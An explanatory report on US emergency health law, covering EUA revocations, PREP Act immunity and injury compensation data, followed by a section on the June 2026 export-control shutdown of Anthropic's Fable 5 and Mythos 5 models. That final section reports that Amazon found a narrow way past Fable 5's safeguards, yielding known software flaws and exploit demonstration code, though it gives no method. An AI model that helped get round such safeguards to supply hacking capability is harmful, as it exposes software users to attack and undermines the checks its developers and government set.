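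The trial's two months were too short to show how long protection would last, and its roughly 22,000 vaccinated people were too few to reveal very rare side effects. After millions of doses, doctors found that the vaccine occasionally caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, and the FDA added a warning. The evidence has otherwise held up well. The *Immunizations Brief* (July 2026) from AMGA, an association of medical groups, noted new studies that again supported the safety of mRNA vaccines such as Pfizer's.

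The FDA revoked the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax authorizations on August 27, 2025, for very different reasons from those it had given for hydroxychloroquine. The FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) cites the loosest ground, "other circumstances", pointing out that approved vaccines were available for older and high-risk people and that widespread immunity had made severe illness less common. It also states that safety concerns were not the basis for the decision.

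The revocation reduced access because the FDA's approvals were narrower than the authorizations had been. Pfizer lost permission to market its vaccine for children under five, and healthy people under 65 could get a COVID-19 vaccine only outside its approved use. *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Pfizer warned that Moderna would be the only supplier for the youngest children, but the FDA rejected its objections. The pediatrician Paul Offit told Al-Faruque that many of the children hospitalized with COVID-19 had been healthy before. The FDA was entitled to conclude that the emergency had passed, but that conclusion did not show that healthy children no longer benefited from vaccination.

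### Ending the COVID-19 declarations

When Kennedy announced the vaccine revocations in August 2025, he said he had kept his promise to end the COVID-19 emergency. But the declarations behind other COVID-19 products were still in force. On June 29, 2026, more than three years after the public health emergency ended, he determined that the circumstances justifying them no longer existed.

The declarations for medical devices will end on December 26, 2026, and the one for drugs and biological products will end on June 29, 2027 (Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026)). The three device declarations cover tests, respirators and other equipment (Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026)). Products that still depend on a declaration when it ends will need ordinary FDA permission to stay on the market.

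HHS said that approved products were now widely available, fewer products relied on emergency powers alone, and manufacturers had had years to prepare. Kennedy said that ending the declarations would reinforce confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted", according to MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations*. The drug declaration will have lasted more than seven years. Under the pre-2013 rules, a Secretary would have had to renew it seven times, and could have reconsidered each time whether it was still needed.

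HHS had some reason to keep the declarations after May 2023. Hospitals and households were still using tests that had only emergency authorization, and an immediate end would have forced those tests off the market. But a company that can sell a product under an EUA has less reason to pay for the studies that full approval requires. If HHS had announced the end dates in 2023, it could have given companies just as much time to apply for full approval and ended the declarations about three years sooner.

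The wording of section 564 also makes ending a declaration awkward. A declaration ends when the Secretary determines that the circumstances justifying it have ceased to exist, but the Secretary must also give advance notice so that companies have time to deal with unapproved stock. HHS has reconciled these requirements by making the determination first and delaying its effect. As a result, the FDA's authorizations for COVID-19 drugs can stay in force for a year after the Secretary determined that the circumstances justifying them had ended.

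### What courts may review

Congress tried to keep judges out of these decisions. Under Section 564(i), actions by the secretaries of HHS, Defense and Homeland Security are "committed to agency discretion". The subsection covers determinations, declarations and the FDA's decisions about products. Its wording nearly matches the Administrative Procedure Act's exception to judicial review, so the government doesn't have to argue, as it would for Section 319, that the statute gives judges no standard to apply.

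In 2020 the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, which wanted wider access to hydroxychloroquine, sued over the FDA's limits on stockpile supplies of the drug. A federal appeals court refused to intervene while the case continued, reasoning that emergency use decisions are exempt from review under the Act. In 2021 it upheld the dismissal of the case for a different reason: the association had not shown that the limits injured any of its members.

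Some challenges remain possible. In *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let the dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims, and the same reasoning should apply to Section 564. A court would probably also hear a claim that the FDA had acted without any legal power, such as by authorizing a drug when no declaration was in force. The evidence for a product is much harder to challenge. A patient who sued on the grounds that 20 people in France were too few to justify the hydroxychloroquine authorization would almost certainly have lost.

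Judges can still decide how an authorization affects other people. In June 2021 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by hospital workers who argued that Section 564 gave them a right to refuse a vaccine their employer required. He ruled that the section sets duties for the HHS Secretary and does not restrict private employers.

Courts can also review ordinary FDA approvals, and the government has used an EUA to get around a ruling against it. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from requiring anthrax vaccination because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. In January 2005 the FDA issued the first EUA, for the same vaccine, and the judge allowed the Pentagon to offer it to troops who volunteered.

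The lack of judicial review is a drawback, because nobody outside the government could force the FDA to defend its March 2020 reading of the hydroxychloroquine studies. But a court might not have protected patients any better. The physicians' association sued for more hydroxychloroquine in June 2020, the month the British trial found no benefit.

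## PREP Act declarations: protection from lawsuits

An emergency use authorization lets a company supply an unapproved product, but a patient injured by that product might still sue. Such claims ordinarily fall under state law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) of December 2005 lets the HHS Secretary block most of them. While a PREP Act declaration covers a countermeasure, nearly everyone who makes, distributes or gives it is immune from suit. People with serious injuries can apply to a federal compensation program instead.

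### A finding about present or future risk

Under 42 U.S.C. 247d-6d, the Secretary must first determine that a disease, health condition or other threat to health is a public health emergency, or that there is a "credible risk" that it may become one. Congress did not define "credible risk." The Secretary can then recommend the manufacture, testing or use of particular countermeasures and declare that legal protection is in effect.

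The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to consider how desirable it is to encourage the development, sale and use of the countermeasure, but it does not require considering the people whom the countermeasure might injure.

The Secretary can issue a PREP Act declaration without first making a Section 319 determination. The dates in the table come from GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, which listed ten declarations in December 2024. The last column gives the year of the first Section 319 determination for that threat, according to ASPR's list.

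| Threat | Protection began | Protection ends | Section 319 determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | October 2008 | December 2027 | None |
| Acute radiation syndrome | October 2008 | December 2027 | None |
| Botulinum toxin | October 2008 | December 2027 | None |
| Pandemic influenza | October 2008 | December 2027 | 2009 (H1N1) |
| Smallpox, mpox and related viruses | October 2008 | December 2032 | 2022 (mpox) |
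| Ebola | December 2014 | December 2028 | None |
| Zika | August 2016 | December 2027 | 2016 (Puerto Rico) |
| Nerve agents and certain insecticides | April 2017 | December 2027 | None |
| COVID-19 | February 2020 | December 2029 | 2020 |
| Marburg virus | November 2020 | December 2028 | None |

Six of the ten threats have never had a Section 319 determination. The Zika determination lapsed in 2017, but protection for Zika countermeasures continues for another decade. Because protection lasts so long, companies know that slow-to-develop products will still be covered when they are ready.

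For one kind of product, PREP Act protection depends on Section 319. In March 2020 Congress extended the Act to industrial respirators, but only those that the Secretary considers a priority during a Section 319 emergency.

Congress also restricted judicial review of the Secretary's decision more than it did in its other health emergency laws. Under the PREP Act, no federal or state court has jurisdiction to review "any action by the Secretary" in making or amending a declaration. Someone who thinks that a credible risk no longer exists therefore cannot challenge the declaration in court on that ground, except perhaps as part of a constitutional claim. Courts can still decide whether a particular injury falls within a declaration.

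Within 30 days, the Secretary must send the relevant congressional committees a report giving the reasons for the declaration and for its scope. A Section 319 determination requires no such explanation.

### What a declaration must specify

For each countermeasure, the Secretary must identify the threat it is meant for, the period of protection, the people who may receive it and the geographic area. The Secretary must also say whether protection depends on how someone obtained the product, for example through a federal contract. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists four types of product that can qualify: products for a pandemic or epidemic, countermeasures against material threats, products with an emergency use authorization, and certain respirators.

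Secretary Kennedy issued a narrow declaration on the Andes strain of hantavirus after the outbreak on the cruise ship Hondius. In HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026), he found a credible risk of a future emergency. No approved treatment or vaccine existed, so he covered only experimental products that people took voluntarily under FDA rules for testing new drugs. He recommended them for people who might have been exposed on the ship and for their close contacts. He set no geographic limit and ended the protection on July 18, 2026, with another month for companies to take back or dispose of unused supplies.

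The limits on population and area restrict immunity less than they appear to. Manufacturers and distributors keep their immunity even if a clinic gives the product to someone outside the named group or area. The clinic keeps its immunity if it could reasonably have believed the patient qualified. The Secretary can later narrow a declaration but cannot remove protection for products already used.

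### Who is immune, and from what

The Act calls those it protects "covered persons". They include the federal government and four other groups:

- manufacturers, along with their suppliers, contractors and parent companies;
- distributors, from airlines that carry the product to pharmacies that sell it;
- program planners, such as state and local governments, and employers or community groups that run a vaccination site; and
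- qualified persons, meaning licensed health workers and anyone else the Secretary names.

Their employees and agents are immune too. The immunity covers claims for death, physical or emotional injury, fear of injury, and damage to property or business. In the Andes notice, HHS wrote that the Act would block, for example, a claim that a manufacturer was negligent in creating a vaccine or that a health worker was negligent in prescribing the wrong dose.

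State courts have applied the immunity to some serious mistakes. In 2021 a school clinic in Vermont gave a six-year-old a COVID-19 vaccine although his parents had refused it. In *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024), the state's highest court ruled that the Act barred the family's suit. *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025) involved a North Carolina clinic that vaccinated a 14-year-old without his or his mother's consent. That state's highest court ruled that the Act blocked the family's battery claim, but it allowed their claim that officials had violated their rights under the state constitution to proceed.

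Nursing homes have tried to use the PREP Act to defend against lawsuits by families who blamed them for COVID-19 deaths. In *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), a federal appeals court sent two such cases back to state court because the families had alleged ordinary negligence, and the court held that the Act's federal claim covers only willful misconduct. State judges could still decide whether the homes were immune.

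### The exception for willful misconduct

An injured person can sue a covered person only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Willful misconduct, a definition that one of the 2026 AI bills borrows, has three parts. The defendant must have:

1. acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
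2. known that there was no legal or factual justification; and
3. disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit.

The plaintiff must prove all three parts, so even recklessness is not enough. A company that ignored a serious safety warning to sell more vaccine might meet the third part, but the plaintiff would still have to prove the first two. The plaintiff also needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not.

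Manufacturers and distributors have a further defense that may matter more than the definition. If federal drug or public health law regulates their conduct, as it does for most of what a vaccine maker does, the conduct cannot count as willful misconduct unless the government has taken enforcement action over it and that action ended in a penalty or remedy, such as a conviction, an injunction or a recall. An injured patient's claim therefore depends on successful government enforcement. Health workers and program planners have a defense if they followed the Secretary's instructions and reported relevant serious injuries to health authorities within seven days of learning of them.

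The plaintiff must also sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and file medical records and a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat the injured person. The plaintiff cannot demand documents from the defendant until three judges have decided whether to dismiss the case. This is a serious obstacle because evidence of what a company intended is usually in its own files. No plaintiff appears to have won a case under this exception.

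### The COVID-19 declaration

Secretary Azar issued the COVID-19 declaration on March 10, 2020, and made the protection retroactive to February 4. HHS had amended it 12 times by the end of 2024. The history in HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) shows that the declaration became a way to change who could provide health care.

In August 2020 Azar added pharmacists who gave routine childhood vaccines to patients aged 3 to 18. In December he added health workers who used telehealth to treat patients in other states, and in 2021 HHS added more groups who could give COVID-19 vaccines. A declaration overrides conflicting state law, so pharmacists could give these vaccines even where state rules would have stopped them.

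According to the Congressional Research Service, the December 2020 amendment also meant that the declaration could cover a claim that someone had failed to give a countermeasure, for instance because it was scarce. A clinic that gave its last dose to an older patient would have a defense if a younger patient then fell ill.

Two days before the Section 319 emergency ended in May 2023, Secretary Becerra amended the declaration to rest on a credible risk of a future emergency. In December 2024, six weeks before he left office, he extended it by five years, to December 31, 2029. He cited continuing outbreaks and the need to stockpile vaccines and treatments. He gave no number of cases or deaths, but did note that nearly 90 percent of Americans lived within five miles of a pharmacy. ASHE's *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029* explains that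 pharmacists who give COVID-19 and flu vaccines have protection whether or not they work under a federal agreement.

The COVID-19 liability shield appears to run until the end of 2029, even though Kennedy moved in June 2026 to end the COVID-19 emergency use declarations. Press accounts disagreed about whether the shield would end too. *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that it would not, and the official record supports this. The Federal Register notice summarized in Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) ends only a declaration made under the emergency use law. The PREP Act declaration is a separate document, and the Secretary would have to publish an amendment to end it early.

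PREP Act protection will cover fewer products, though. When the device declarations end, a COVID-19 test that has only an emergency use authorization will generally lose protection for later use unless its maker gets ordinary FDA permission. Vaccines with full FDA approval can keep their protection.

Kennedy decided that emergency use was no longer justified but left a finding of emergency risk in place. These decisions can be consistent because the two laws set different tests. A new variant can remain a credible future threat after COVID-19 stops justifying the use of unapproved products. But the same could be true of almost any dangerous virus, so the credible risk test gives a Secretary little reason ever to stop renewing a declaration.

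### What injured people receive

The PREP Act also set up the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency within HHS, runs. It pays for medical care, part of a person's lost income and a death benefit for survivors. The law provides for payment only after Congress has supplied the money. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these totals for June 1, 2026:

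| | All claims | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 | 14,152 |
| Awaiting a decision | 6,756 | 6,745 |
| Decided | 8,004 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 149 | 109 |
| Paid | 90 | 60 |
| Denied: medical records missing | 3,081 | 2,944 |
| Denied: filed too late | 2,673 | 2,633 |
| Denied: cause or serious injury not proved | 1,682 | 1,457 |
| Denied: product not covered or not named | 419 | 264 |

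HRSA found only 1.5 percent of the COVID-19 claims it decided eligible. But about three-quarters of the denials were for missing records or late filing, so HRSA never decided whether a countermeasure had caused those injuries. Of the claims where it did decide this, it found about 7 percent eligible.

Claimants must file within a year of receiving the countermeasure, even if symptoms appear months later. A letter of intent meets the deadline, but this helps only people who know about the program. Claimants must then prove that the product directly caused the injury with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence". HRSA officials told GAO that such evidence was limited for COVID-19 products because they were new.

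The program was also badly unprepared. It had received 491 claims in its first decade and had four staff when the pandemic began. Until September 2021 it accepted claims only by mail. By June 2024, claims that went through medical review were taking an average of 24 months. HRSA has since decided about 4,500 more claims, and at that pace it would need about three years to clear the rest.

A claimant can ask HRSA to reconsider but cannot submit new documents or appeal to a court. By July 2024, panels had reviewed 392 such requests and reversed three decisions.

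Most payments are small. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) reports that the program had paid just over $13 million on 81 claims by March 2026. Three awards made up about $10 million of this, the largest being $5.9 million for a clotting disorder linked to a COVID-19 vaccine. Sixty claimants received less than $10,000 each. HRSA's (2025) list of payments includes $30.93 to a person who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after an H1N1 vaccine. The program generally pays only what insurance and other sources do not, so people with severe illnesses can receive small awards.

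The federal program for routine vaccines, which Congress created in 1986, is much more generous. According to KFF, the program has found 48 percent of decided petitions compensable and has paid $4.89 billion. Claimants have three years from their first symptoms to file and need to show only that the vaccine probably caused the injury. The program usually pays their lawyers even if they lose, and they can appeal to a court.

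Approval rates differ partly because the claims differ. People filed about 16 claims per million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 2.6 per million for routine vaccines, so the COVID-19 claims probably include more that no program would have paid. The routine program also presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries, including common shoulder injuries, while COVID-19 products still had no such list in mid-2026.

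### Would companies act without immunity?

Supporters of the PREP Act argue that companies would hesitate to make an emergency product if one rare side effect could bring thousands of lawsuits. A new vaccine may go to hundreds of millions of healthy people within months, before anyone can detect very rare harms.

There is good historical evidence for this argument. In 1976 insurers refused to cover makers of the swine flu vaccine, and the vaccination campaign could not begin until Congress made the federal government liable for injury claims. In the 1980s some companies stopped making childhood vaccines because of legal costs, and others raised their prices. In 2020 makers of industrial respirators worried that they would be sued if they sold them to hospitals, so Congress added respirators to the Act.

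These examples show that companies wanted protection from large legal bills, but not that the protection had to be as broad as the PREP Act's. In 1976, injured people could still bring claims against the government. COVID-19 vaccine makers also had advance orders worth billions of dollars, so nobody can tell how much immunity sped them up.

Critics have a strong case that injured people received too little compensation. The government asked people to take new products for everyone's benefit and gave the companies immediate protection, while claimants faced a short deadline and a long wait. Poor compensation can also weaken an emergency response. In 2003 the government hoped to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox, but fewer than 40,000 took part, and many health workers worried about who would pay if the vaccine made them ill. Congress passed a compensation law months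 into the campaign, and the PREP Act later copied its benefits.

The government could compensate people better and still keep immunity in place. Americans received more than 670 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023. If the government had compensated 1.89 claims per million doses, as the routine program does, and paid that program's average of about $394,000 per claim, the total would have been about $500 million, or 75 cents a dose. This is a rough estimate, because COVID-19 vaccines may injure people more or less often than routine ones. Still, the cost would have been small compared with the tens of billions of dollars the government spent on developing and buying the vaccines.

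### Proposals for reform

Some members of Congress want to end the immunity, and in July 2025 Representative Thomas Massie introduced a bill to repeal the PREP Act. Repeal would let people sue over future products, but it would do little for those already injured unless Congress also reopened their old claims. Companies that had relied on the immunity would challenge that reopening in court. Repeal would also remove the assurance that companies now have when they develop products against anthrax or Ebola.

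Other proposals would keep the immunity and improve compensation. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, a 2023 bill, would have moved COVID-19 vaccines into the routine program and raised its payments. Another proposal would replace the countermeasures program with one that is funded in advance and starts automatically in a public health emergency. According to KFF, neither had advanced by May 2026. The second proposal would better prepare the government for the next pandemic because it would pay for reviewers before claims arrived.

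HHS can make one improvement without Congress by listing injuries that COVID-19 products are presumed to cause. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July 2026 that the department planned to do this, and that it expected to propose the rule in November and take comments until January 2027. The list would probably include heart inflammation after vaccination. A person with a listed injury whose symptoms began within the stated time would no longer have to prove that the product caused it.

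Kennedy would decide what goes on the list, and he once called a COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made. The law allows him to list an injury only if the scientific evidence is compelling, but unlike the rules for routine vaccines, it does not require him to consult outside experts. A list that went beyond the evidence could persuade people that the vaccines cause diseases they do not. A list that followed the evidence could help some of the 2,633 people who filed COVID-19 claims too late, because the program's rules can give people another year to file when a new list makes them eligible.

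## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude models

Congress wrote the health statutes to deal with drugs, diseases and disasters, and by June 2026 it had passed nothing comparable for AI. When the Commerce Department concluded that month that two of Anthropic's models posed a national security risk, it used export control law instead. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

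| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of advanced models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for all customers |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed organizations use Mythos 5 again |
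| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The voluntary framework

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

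Trump specified that nothing in the framework authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But he left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

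Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies', according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

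The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)). A person close to Anthropic denied that officials had asked for cooperation. By the company's account, the government called at about 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on several calls that the weakness was narrow and did not agree to withdraw the models.

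The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline would have passed. Anthropic therefore had an afternoon to respond, which was little time to assess a threat officials had not described in detail.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to the two models without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

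### An export law for a model that stays at home

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice to a company that a specified export now needs a license. These letters take effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had regularly used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly.

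The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

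The main legal dispute was whether using Fable 5 from abroad involves an export. When a user in France sends a question and receives an answer, the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Export law also treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who never sees the weights or the source code has not received the technology.

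Commerce's past advice supports that argument. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not already cover it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called Commerce's authority "plausible" but noted that the facts were murky. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items could include tools for cyberattacks, so some of Fable 5's answers might count as exports. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would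 help anyone build.

Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a program's machine-readable version, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

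The second ground was also narrower than the order. It concerns military intelligence agencies in particular countries, but Lutnick required a license for nearly every foreigner. He could have argued that a hostile agency might act through a user in a friendly country, but he apparently did not explain the choice. Export law probably gave Commerce good grounds to control the weights. Controlling them would have restricted some of Anthropic's foreign employees without affecting ordinary users.

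No court decided whether Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

### Who made the decision

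Lutnick signed the letter, but Quartz (2026) reported that Trump personally authorized the restriction. Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had discussed the model with other senior officials that morning.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter (S&P Global (2026)).

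Kessler's answer may not cover both legal grounds. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Representative Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans had asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler described how officials usually issue is-informed letters, but that doesn't settle whether this part of the Act required more.

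Officials did consult some experts informally. A White House official told Politico that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". But the NSA was not a neutral reviewer, because it was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic had earlier given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, and officials suspected the company of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off the company's access soon after the government asked.

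### The evidence

The government published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it, but the press obtained copies of the letter within days. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, notes that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

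Kessler later denied that a phone call had prompted the decision. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, does such assessments, but he did not describe what CAISI had found before June 12.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow weakness that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. It said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

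Several outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that this weakness did little harm by itself. It does not fully address the government's concern, because Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous for general release. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Officials could reasonably worry that a small gap in the safeguards meant there were larger ones.

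But nobody had publicly shown that a larger gap existed. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a way to broadly defeat the safeguards without finding one. It also argued that recalling a model over a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Experts think all current models have some such weaknesses, so the government needed to say how serious one must be to justify a shutdown, but it never published a threshold.

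Some of the government's complaints concerned Anthropic's attitude more than the model. A person familiar with officials' thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June 2 executive order. But agencies had until August to design the framework in that order, so companies had little to follow on June 12.

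Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before release and explicitly approved it. That approval offered little legal protection, because the executive order had not set up a system for approving models.

### Two steps back to normal

On June 26 Lutnick wrote that talks had made "significant progress" and let listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls even though it had more safeguards, because the government could vet the users of Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

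He withdrew the controls on both models four days later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said publicly that BIS had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

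Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it blocked harmless requests more often. The company said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker, but CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic's summary.

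Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane had represented Legion, but its description of the letter is consistent with the press reports. The original restrictions had no expiry date and, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, would have lasted until BIS revised or rescinded them.

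Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score weaknesses in safeguards. They propose to score each weakness by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A scale like this could supply the missing threshold, though the companies drafting it would also be subject to it.

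### Effects on other companies and countries

The shutdown interrupted work unrelated to Chinese or Russian intelligence. Legion's Canadian developers lost a tool they depended on, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

Other developers had reason to be more cautious. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal". Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The framework was still formally voluntary, but a company that declined to take part now risked abruptly losing its product.

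### Stronger powers or clearer limits

Some critics thought the government had too little power over dangerous models. Before the shutdown, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat had argued that the June 2 executive order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because the framework was not binding (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). On June 10, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power, provided that Congress set out a fair process based on technical facts.

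Others were more worried about arbitrary power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the restrictions a significant escalation in the politicization of AI, though he also blamed Anthropic for inviting far-reaching controls. *The Fable Fiasco*, by his colleagues at the institute, described the restrictions as the preclearance system that Trump had disclaimed ten days earlier. Alex Stamos, who organized the security experts' letter, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that when an aircraft is grounded, Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must fix, but Anthropic had no written standard to meet.

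Anthropic's history with the administration made these fears more plausible. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the two disputes were separate, and Amazon's report did give officials a reason to act that was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. But without published evidence or a common standard, outsiders could not tell whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

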